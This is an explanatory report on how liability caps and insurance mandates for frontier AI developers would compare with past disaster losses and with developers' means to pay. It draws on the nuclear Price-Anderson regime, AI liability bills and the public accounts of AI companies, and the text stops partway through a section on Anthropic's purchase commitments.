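# How past disaster losses compare with what frontier AI developers could pay

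## How a loss, a liability cap and a firm's means are compared

When a company harms people, they can sue it, and a court that finds it liable orders it to pay damages. A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages one party must pay for one event. Operators of nuclear power stations in the United States have long had one. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar cap for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under the proposal, a developer would have to pay for a catastrophe its model caused even if it had not been careless, no other party would be liable, and the damages would stop at a fixed sum. Trout argues that without the cap, insurers would have to charge prohibitive premiums for such large and uncertain risks.

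Some politicians want to expand AI companies' liability. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that the makers of a recklessly built AI product should be held responsible for the damage it does. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he plans a bill that would make companies liable for the acts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that they design recklessly. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026.

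The effect of a liability cap depends on the size of the loss and on how much the firm could pay. If a developer could pay $100 billion and the cap is $10 billion, the victims of a very large disaster lose most of what they would otherwise have received. If the developer could pay only $5 billion, the same cap makes no difference to what they receive. Past disasters give a scale for the loss, and company accounts give one for the firm's means, but each can be measured in several ways, and the results differ by large factors.

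### Four sizes of one disaster

If an AI agent with access to a power network's control software caused a four-day blackout across a large region, newspapers could correctly report four different figures for the damage.

The largest figure for a disaster's losses will usually be the economic loss, a study's estimate of all the harm the event did to society, whoever bore it. It includes lost factory output, spoiled food and, if the economists put a money value on them, deaths. The insured loss is the part that insurers pay, so it depends on who had cover and what their policies exclude. For a blackout, the insured loss could be a small part of the economic loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure.

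The recoverable loss is the part of the harm for which a court would award damages against a given defendant. Victims have to show that this defendant caused their loss and, under many rules, that it was careless. American courts commonly refuse damages for lost income when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage, so an undamaged restaurant that had to close for four days might recover nothing. Insurers who have paid a claim can often sue in the victim's place, so the insured loss and the recoverable loss overlap.

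The last figure is the sum paid, which is the money the responsible firm hands over in judgments and settlements. It may be less than the recoverable loss because the parties settle for less or the firm runs out of money. Victims receive less than the sum paid. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites a survey of the American tort system in which only 42% of defendants' payments reached victims, and lawyers were among the main recipients of the rest.

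A cap limits damages, so the figure to compare with it is the recoverable loss, the part of the loss that courts would award. Most published figures for disasters are economic loss estimates or insured losses, so it is easy to compare the wrong figure with a cap. A disaster with an estimated economic loss of $100 billion would not reach a $10 billion cap if courts would award only $8 billion of that loss.

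### Three sizes of one firm

Liquid funds are cash, cash equivalents and investments that a firm can sell quickly. A firm can use them to pay victims within weeks, but the figure doesn't subtract debt. A company with $50 billion in liquid funds may owe lenders $60 billion, and in a bankruptcy, lenders with security over particular assets are generally paid before accident victims.

Net assets are total assets minus total liabilities, as stated in the firm's accounts. This measure accounts for debt and includes data centres, chips and offices, but at book value, which can be far from what a buyer would pay. A firm that has to sell its AI chips quickly will probably get less than their book value. Much of a developer's value is also hard to resell. Trout notes that intangible assets such as algorithms and know-how are often hard to sell, or largely lost, when a firm defaults, and that skilled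 staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

Market value is the share price times the number of shares, or for a private firm the value that investors agreed in its last funding round. It reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, and for a fast-growing AI company it can be many times the net assets. A firm can't pay damages directly from its market value. It can turn some of that value into cash by selling new shares, but investors are least likely to want them after a disaster. Claimants can't collect from the existing shareholders' other wealth, because of limited liability. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, explains that under this rule a shareholder can lose no more than the amount invested. The rule can also protect a rich parent company from claims against its subsidiary,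 unless a court disregards the legal separation between them and holds the parent liable.

For victims, the relevant amount is the firm's ability to pay, meaning the most it could pay after an event from its liquid funds, asset sales, insurance and new capital. Firms do not report this amount in their accounts. For a firm with little debt, it will usually be between the firm's liquid funds and its market value. Any single estimate rests on a judgement about how buyers, lenders and investors would behave in a crisis.

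### Why limited means weaken the incentive to take care

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for. Some lawyers use the term only for people with no assets, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses it for any shortfall, so even a very large firm can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. Most later work on the subject builds on that article's model.

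It has few parts. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each further dollar of care lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes a loss L. Society does best when the firm picks the x that makes the total of care and expected harm as small as possible:

x + p(x) · L

At that point the last dollar of care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. Now let the firm have assets A, smaller than L, and let it be strictly liable, which means that it must pay whenever it causes harm, careless or not. It can lose no more than A, so the total that it tries to make small is

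x + p(x) · A

When a firm's assets are smaller than the loss it could cause, reducing the chance of an accident saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care. In Shavell's example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. The lower the firm's assets, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none.

The same gap affects the decision to start a dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident there could cost billions, but the utility decides to build the plant because it can lose at most $100 million.

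### The payment formula and the three bands

A liability cap C puts a second ceiling next to the firm's own poverty. The firm pays whichever is smallest of the loss, the cap and its means:

payment = min(L, C, A)

L is the recoverable loss, and A is the amount a firm without insurance can pay. Without a cap, the firm pays min(L, A), a formula Shavell (2005) also uses, with different letters. If A exceeds the cap, C, losses fall into three bands. The firm pays losses below C in full. For losses between C and A, it pays only C, though it would pay in full without the cap. No rule can make the firm pay in full for a loss greater than A.

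Take a firm that could pay $130 billion and a cap of $16 billion, figures chosen for illustration, and try three losses on them.

| Recoverable loss | Band | Paid with the cap | Paid without the cap | Removed by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Below the cap | $10 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion | Above the cap, within ability to pay | $16 billion | $60 billion | $44 billion |
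| $300 billion | Beyond ability to pay | $16 billion | $130 billion | $114 billion |

In the last row, victims receive $16 billion of a $300 billion loss and go without the other $284 billion. The cap accounts for $114 billion of that shortfall. The firm's limited means account for the remaining $170 billion, which it could not have paid even without a cap.

A firm's incentive to prevent a disaster depends on its expected liability, which is the chance of the disaster times the payment. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected liability is $16 million with the cap and $130 million without it. It would be $300 million if the firm had to bear the full loss. A safety measure that halves the chance would be worth $150 million to society, $65 million to the firm without a cap and $8 million to the firm with one. If the measure costs $40 million, only the uncapped firm would buy it. If it costs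 $100 million, neither would, although society would gain.

A negligence rule gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care. Under negligence the firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks due, so a careful firm escapes liability. If the court regards the $100 million measure as due care, the uncapped firm will install it, since it spends $100 million to avoid an expected liability of $130 million. Shavell proves more generally that, under negligence, injurers start to take efficient care at a level of assets below the loss they might cause. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, likewise finds that the incentives under the two rules diverge once the injurer cannot pay in full. But a low cap can remove this advantage. With a cap of $16 billion, the firm would be spending $100 million to avoid an expected liability of $16 million, so it would choose not to install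 the measure.

The cap affects the decision to go ahead with a project in the same way. Under strict liability, and leaving the cost of care aside, a project that promises a profit of $50 million goes ahead only with the cap. One that promises $200 million goes ahead with or without it, even though the expected harm is $300 million. However, if the project also brings large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, full liability could stop a worthwhile project. Trout offers these wider benefits as a further reason to keep premiums affordable.

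All of this assumes that the firm's means exceed the cap. A firm that could pay only $5 billion pays $5 billion for any larger loss, whether or not the $16 billion cap applies. A cap changes the payment only when both the loss (L) and the firm's means (A) exceed the cap (C). Small AI companies can easily have means below the cap, because software lets them reach many people with little capital. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young firms that sell automated legal help to thousands of users and whose assets may not cover even a fraction of the damage from a systematic error.

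Trout (2024) responds to the objection that a cap encourages carelessness by arguing that insolvency already limits what developers pay, and that lawmakers should set the cap well above that limit. By the formula, such a cap doesn't reduce what victims receive. Trout adds that a cap far above, for example, $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. The paper gives no data for this claim, which in Shavell's model would be true only if further spending on care barely lowered the chance of disaster.

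### What compulsory insurance changes

If the law makes the firm carry insurance cover of I, the money available to victims becomes

payment = min(L, C, A + I)

with part of it now coming from the insurer. (Strictly, the premium comes out of A, but for a rare event it is small beside the cover.) For the firm with $5 billion, cover of $11 billion raises the payment on a $300 billion loss from $5 billion to $16 billion, which is the cap. For the firm with $130 billion the same cover changes nothing in the total, since the cap already held the payment at $16 billion; it only moves some of the bill to the insurer. Insurance therefore adds to what victims receive where the firm's own means are below the cap, and this is why Trout's proposal for a high cap comes with an insurance mandate.

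Insurance has to be compulsory because judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A mandate makes the injurer pay for more of the risk in advance. In Shavell's 2005 article, a person with assets of $100,000 runs a 1% risk of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so someone who gains only $3,000 from the activity will give it up.

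Whether insurance also makes firms more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If it can, it will charge careful firms less, which gives firms a reason to take care that they lacked before. Otherwise it has to charge every firm the same, and in Shavell's 1986 model a fully insured firm then takes no care. For that case the 2005 article considers an asset requirement, which bars firms below a set level of wealth from the activity. This does not reduce any firm's care, but it shuts out some poorer firms whose work is worth more than the risk. Trout expects insurers of AI catastrophes to inspect closely, as nuclear insurers do with their own engineers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards and review incidents.

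A statute alone also cannot raise I above the amount of cover that insurers will sell. The reinsurer Munich Re offers policies for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports, and the head of the AI insurer Testudo told the paper that cover in the billions does not exist. Trout estimates that the most one company can buy commercially, across all its policies, is about $20 billion. With that much insurance and $130 billion of its own, a firm with no liability cap could pay only half of a recoverable loss of $300 billion.

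Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets. As Trout points out, it leaves out the future profits that bankruptcy would destroy, and the prospect of losing them may make a developer more careful than its current assets suggest. The model also leaves out managers, who may care more about winning a race or keeping a reputation than about any sum a court could take from the company.

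## How large existing and proposed liability caps are

Using the payment formula requires a value for the cap, C. Existing caps for nuclear accidents and oil spills range from under $200 million to about $16 billion, and some countries set no limit. Proposals for AI vary more. An Illinois bill would let some developers pay nothing for a catastrophe. A model bill from an advocacy group would make developers pay even if they had been careful, and it specifies no cap.

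### How the Price-Anderson Act arrives at $16 billion

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability to the public for an accident at an American nuclear plant at about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The plant's owner must first buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. If the damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, paying a "retrospective premium" of up to about $158 million per reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so these premiums can raise $15.0 billion, or $15.5 billion with the site's own insurance. A surcharge of up to 5% on the premiums accounts for the rest of the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the same amounts per site and per reactor for July 2025. The cap changes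 with the number of reactors and is adjusted for inflation every five years.

Congress set the cap at the sum of the money that insurers and reactor owners have committed, not at an estimate of how much harm an accident could do. Insurers supply only about 3% of that sum. Any one company would pay far less than $16 billion. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $165.9 million of its own money to the victims of an accident there, since its insurer pays the first $500 million and other owners pay nearly all the rest. A company with twenty reactors would pay up to $3.3 billion.

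An AI version would have far fewer members. If five developers had to provide the same $15.8 billion in retrospective premiums, each would owe about $3.2 billion after a disaster at any one of them.

In 1957 the cap on liability for an American nuclear accident was $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the federal government $500 million, according to a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay after an accident, at $5 million per reactor. When the Commission licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, private money covered the full $560 million and the federal share fell to zero. Later amendments raised the payment per reactor, and the cap rose with it. A scheme with only a handful of AI developers might likewise need public money at the start.

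Collecting the full $16 billion would take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in retrospective premiums in a year. Insurance and premiums together would provide about $2.8 billion in the first year. Title 42 of the U.S. Code lets the Commission ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress approves, and the owners' later payments cover the debt with interest. Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it must approve any payments beyond 15% of the cap. The court must also approve a plan that sets money aside for injuries that appear only years later.

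Victims depend on Congress for compensation above the cap because they can't sue the reactor owners for the excess. The President has 90 days after the court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The statute commits Congress to "full and prompt compensation" but does not name a source of funds. Congress may impose a new tax on the owners to cover the excess, so the industry's total payments could exceed the cap.

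The upper part of the scheme has never been used, because no accident has exhausted a site's own insurance. The largest case so far is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which American insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Trout calls the nuclear regime a successful precedent. Insurers have kept covering a frightening risk for more than sixty years, but no one has tested how well the regime would compensate victims of a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that some unlikely accidents could cause claims above the cap.

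The cap applies to each nuclear incident, so the total limit depends on how lawyers count incidents. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for simultaneous releases from three reactors at one American site, as happened at Fukushima, would be $47.8 billion. Counting incidents would be harder under an AI law. If copies of one model damaged ten power companies in the same week, a cap of $16 billion per event could limit liability to $16 billion or $160 billion, depending on whether the damage counted as one event or ten.

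### Strict liability and the channeling of claims

In exchange for the cap, the industry gives up most of its legal defences. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Reactor owners cannot argue that a victim's own conduct contributed to the accident, or that a suit came too late if it was filed within three years of the victim discovering the injury and its cause. They can still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

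Channeling means directing all claims to one party. Victims can bring their claim to the reactor's operator and don't have to work out whether a faulty valve or a bad design caused the accident. In the American version, the operator's financial protection covers anyone who may be legally liable, including designers, suppliers and maintenance firms. At Three Mile Island, it covered the plant's owners and the companies that had supplied its equipment and engineering. For an AI disaster, the equivalent parties would be the cloud provider, the company that built a product on the model and perhaps the customer who gave it access to a control system.

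The scheme pays only for harm to the public. Cleaning up the plant at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid on the public's claims. Owners must now carry a separate $1.06 billion of property insurance per site for such work. A disaster estimate that includes the responsible company's own repairs is therefore too large to compare with a cap of this type.

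### Unlimited liability and caps that conduct can lift

Japan's Compensation Act of 1961 makes the nuclear operator alone strictly liable, with no cap (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024). The operator of a large plant must hold financial security of 120 billion yen, roughly $0.8 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, but still owes any compensation above that amount. In practice, the operator can pay only what its means allow, so Japan has a public corporation that helps operators pay when compensation exceeds the security (Japanese Law Translation). JAIF, the association of Japan's nuclear companies, reports a call for an early review of unlimited liability so that developers of new plants can better predict their risks.

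Germany, which closed its last power reactors in 2023, also chose unlimited liability and required security of up to €2.5 billion. The revised Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly western European states, took effect in 2022 and requires members to make a nuclear operator liable for at least €700 million. They may choose a higher limit or no limit.

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well pays for the whole cleanup, plus damages up to a cap. Congress first set the cap at $75 million, and it has been about $168 million since 2023. The cap does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. BP paid far more than the cap after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. The Price-Anderson cap has no such exception, so it protects even a grossly negligent reactor owner.

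An exception for bad conduct can restore some of the incentive that a low cap removes. In the earlier example, a developer with $130 billion would not spend $100 million to halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $300 billion loss, because a fixed cap of $16 billion kept its expected liability at $16 million. If a court would treat that omission as gross negligence and lift the cap, the developer's expected liability without the measure rises to $130 million. With the measure, the cap still applies and the developer's expected costs are $108 million, made up of the $100 million it spends and $8 million in expected liability, so it saves money by taking the measure. This works only if courts can recognise gross negligence in AI development, which has few settled safety standards.

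### How much cover insurers will sell

The Price-Anderson Act requires owners of large reactors to buy the maximum cover available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, so the amount they buy is an unusually direct measure of what the private market will insure. That amount is $500 million per site, all of it written by a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). ANI's *Insurance* describes the figure as a lifetime aggregate limit, which means that it caps the total for all claims over the life of the policy. In 1957 the maximum was $60 million. American consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since then, so insurers now offer less in real terms than they did before the industry had any track record.

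Insurers limit how much cover they offer nuclear sites because one accident could cost them the full amount, and the small number of sites paying premiums would bring in little income to recover the loss. Price does not seem to be the main obstacle to larger cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover.

Trout's estimate of $20 billion for one company's total commercial cover is forty times what the nuclear pool sells per site and four hundred times the $50 million limit that Munich Re offers for errors by AI models. A large company can combine many policies for different risks, but few of them may cover an AI catastrophe. The $20 billion is better read as an upper limit on what the insurance market could provide than as an amount a developer could buy today.

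Trout (2025) does not expect the market to fill this gap on its own, and recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, designed so that the major developers form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single company to cover its own risks. A captive adds little to the money available to victims (A) because its capital comes from the company it insures.

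A mutual insurer also gives each developer a financial reason to watch the others. Trout cites the nuclear utilities' mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

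### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would apply the nuclear industry's model of limited, strict and exclusive liability to frontier AI. It would cover a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define such events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Smaller harms would stay under ordinary law. Developers would lose most defences based on their own care or the victim's conduct, much as reactor owners do after a severe radioactive release.

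Besides its legal purpose, exclusive liability lets insurers commit more money to the one liable party. If victims could sue the developer, the cloud provider and the customer over the same event, an insurer that covered all three might have to pay three times. Trout also expects compulsory insurance to correct a bias in who leads the industry. Developers that most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest, and a premium makes them pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

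Price-Anderson, the nuclear precedent, sets the cap at the amount of money already committed, so all liability below the cap is funded. Trout would instead set the cap well above what developers could pay. For example, if a developer had $130 billion, insurance of $20 billion and a cap of $200 billion, victims of a $300 billion loss would receive $150 billion. The developer would owe them another $50 billion but could not pay it.

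It is hard to see how a $200 billion cap would keep premiums affordable, which is one of Trout's main reasons for having a cap. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, whether or not the law caps liability. The cap would hold premiums down only if the law required insurance up to the full $200 billion, and Trout later estimated that the market could supply about a tenth of that. Trout envisages government reinsurance or indemnity for risks that private insurers cannot take. With a cap this large, the government would probably be the main insurer, as it was for nuclear power in 1957.

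The paper mentions $200 billion only when remarking that a much higher cap would not make developers more careful, and it doesn't recommend $200 billion as the cap. Whether that amount is far more than a developer could pay depends on the developer and the year.

### Bills that would shield developers or extend their liability

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, would replace the cap with a conditional exemption. A developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it must publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must have followed the protocol before release. A developer with such a protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for the largest models or by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models.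 Cutinello reported in The Daily Line that the bill is an initiative of OpenAI.

The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A cap limits what a developer owes for a large harm, but this bill would remove liability for critical harms entirely if the developer met its conditions, even if the developer was negligent. Such a developer could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage and nothing for $1.1 billion. The exemption may be meant to reward good safety practice, but a developer could follow its published protocol and still be careless about a danger that the protocol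 missed.

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on February 4, 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, the date of the bill's last extended deadline. The record lists no floor vote.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill, dated July 2026, with nearly the same threshold but the opposite result. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. Harm would be counted per event or over any 12 months, so a series of smaller failures could qualify. The summary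 mentions no cap on damages. The bill has legal force only where a legislature adopts it.

The model bill would also increase the money available to victims. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any of them. If a poor developer adapted a rich developer's model, the rich one could therefore end up paying most of the damages. A developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from adapted versions. Contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void. The bill would exempt deployers and end users from the new liability but preserve existing claims against them, so the channeling would be less complete than under Price-Anderson.

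Two more Illinois bills would extend liability through product law, which lets victims sue over defects. *Bill Status for SB 3502* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) describes suits against developers for defective design and shows that the bill went to the Senate's AI and social media subcommittee on February 18. SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly), would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changed a product or, in some cases, deliberately misused it.

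The Illinois bill that got furthest, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish safety information and undergo annual outside audits, but it does not deal with damages. It needed only the governor's signature when McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* appeared. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency would enforce it, and private citizens could not sue under it. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that amendments made clear the bill creates no civil liability.

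The maximum fine in such a law does not limit the damages a developer could owe, though news reports can make it look like a liability cap. Fines go to the state and punish a breach of the rules, even one that harmed nobody, while damages compensate victims. California's similar law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but a court could still award billions to people harmed by the same model under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

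### Three cap levels to compare with losses

Three round figures cover the range of these laws and proposals:

- $1 billion is close to the security that Japan requires and to the minimum liability in the revised Paris Convention. It is also the property damage at which SB 3444 would remove liability and the Future of Life Institute's bill would make it strict.
- $16 billion is the Price-Anderson cap, and a little below Trout's estimate of the most commercial insurance that one company can buy.
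- $200 billion is Trout's example of a very high cap, more than twelve times the Price-Anderson limit.

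## What AI developers own, owe and are worth

A liability cap reduces what victims receive only when the developer could have paid more than the cap. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much the specialised AI developers could pay, because the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private companies. Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, as part of its application to sell shares to the public, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI is still private and may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers (2026). Other leading American developers belong to publicly traded groups, such as Alphabet, which owns Google, and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

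| Company and date of accounts | Liquid funds | Net assets | Yearly operating cash flow | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | $131.8 billion, before raising about $105 billion in November | about $120 billion (rough estimate for June) | $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | $1.3 trillion on November 19, or $1.8 trillion diluted |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | more than $73 billion (unconfirmed) | – | – | $1.25 trillion (reported target, autumn 2026) |
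| SpaceX, June 2026 | – | – | – | $1.77 trillion at listing |
| Alphabet, December 2024 | $96 billion | $325 billion | $125 billion | over $2 trillion |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | $95 billion | $343 billion | $136 billion | over $3 trillion |
| Amazon, December 2024 | $101 billion | $286 billion | $116 billion | over $2 trillion |
| Meta, December 2024 | $78 billion | $183 billion | $91 billion | over $1 trillion |

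The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta come from annual accounts and are one to two years older than Anthropic's. They give a sense of scale, but heavy spending on data centres has since changed these companies' finances. For example, Meta now wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

The large groups differ from Anthropic mainly in operating cash flow, the money a company's normal business brings in after running costs. At its 2024 rate, Alphabet would take less than seven weeks to earn the $16 billion of the Price-Anderson cap. Anthropic would take about two years at its early 2026 rate, based on the $3.9 billion that thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives for the first half of that year. A large group could therefore pay a big judgment in instalments out of income, while Anthropic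 would have to pay mostly out of money raised from investors. However, operating cash flow does not subtract the cost of new data centres, and the large groups have already promised much of their cash flow to builders and chip makers.

### Anthropic's money before and after its listing

Anthropic had $20.28 billion in liquid funds at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that on June 30, 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Together these come to $131.7 billion, more than six times the amount six months earlier. The total was almost the same on September 30, at $131.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,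 but has pared gains since* (2026).

Unused bank credit would bring the September figure to $146.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). But banks usually attach conditions to such credit, and a developer facing huge claims might not meet them.

The listing then brought in more money than Anthropic had planned. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, the company still expected to offer 825 million shares at between $70 and $78. A day later, it and some existing shareholders sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About 956 million of the shares were new, so Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according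 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

The two sales brought Anthropic about $105 billion before fees. With the September total, that gives it about $237 billion in liquid funds, less whatever it has spent since. The firm with $130 billion in the earlier examples therefore resembles Anthropic before its listing. After the listing, Anthropic's liquid funds alone exceed the $200 billion that Trout used as an example of a very high cap.

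### Why a loss of $80.7 billion cost little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue of $16.3 billion. Its operating loss, which covers only its core business, was much smaller, at $693 million. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar financial instruments.

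A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and receives a note that converts into shares currently worth $1 billion. If the shares quadruple in value, the note is worth about $4 billion. Anthropic's accounts treat the note as a debt at its current value, so the debt grows by $3 billion and the company records a $3 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. When the note converts, Anthropic gives the investor shares and the debt disappears from its accounts.

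So the losses grew because investors thought the company was worth more. The net loss reached $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, and this accounting charge made up about $94.3 billion of it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Victims could recover more if the notes have converted to shares before a disaster. A noteholder is a lender and has a claim on a bankrupt company's assets alongside the victims, while a shareholder gets nothing until all the lenders and victims have been paid in full. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Amazon held $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible debt. If a disaster sank the share price before conversion, a noteholder would do better to remain a lender, provided the terms allowed it.

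The notes also make net assets hard to measure. A rough estimate can treat all the notes as if they had already been converted to shares. By June 30 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and had an accumulated deficit (total losses since its founding) of $132.9 billion. Thezvi attributes $113.2 billion of that deficit to changes in the value of notes and similar instruments, which leaves $19.7 billion in other losses. Subtracting these other losses from the capital raised gives net assets of about $121 billion, or roughly $225 billion with the money from November. The true figure is lower if some of the capital was ordinary debt.

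### OpenAI, SpaceX and smaller developers

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because the available figures come from leaks or from people who relayed what the company told investors. One such figure puts its cash and securities at more than $73 billion in early 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, apparently for 2025. That is an operating loss of $20.9 billion, so $73 billion would last about three and a half years at the same rate. The net loss was $60.4 billion. capefearadvisors attributes the difference of roughly $40 billion between the two losses to the same kind of accounting charge as at Anthropic.

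OpenAI's liquid funds may have grown since then, as it is seeking new investment. The Paypers reports that OpenAI wants investors to value it at $1.25 trillion before they add their money. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030, according to Mint. This projection is not a debt, but it shows how soon OpenAI might spend money that could otherwise go to victims.

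SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. It has since agreed to lease AI chips and servers in a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo. Much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites, but people harmed by an xAI model could draw on that value only if they had a claim against SpaceX itself. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, so it would lose a customer if a disaster ruined Anthropic.

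Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal. If a court held either company partly liable for a disaster caused by Anthropic's model, for example as Anthropic's cloud provider, the disaster would also reduce the value of one of that company's largest investments.

Smaller developers have far less. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax each raised roughly $0.6 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Firms of this size would run out of money long before their payments reached a $16 billion cap.

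### Which commitments Anthropic can cancel

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services in the future. Accountants usually do not record it as a debt until the supplier delivers, and they treat leases that have not yet started similarly. A company with large net assets may therefore have promised its suppliers several times that amount.

The contracts in Anthropic's October filing could add up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch cite. Anthropic had left its own total blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2 the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September 30. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion. About half of it is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning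 numbers* (2026), and payments run to 2045.

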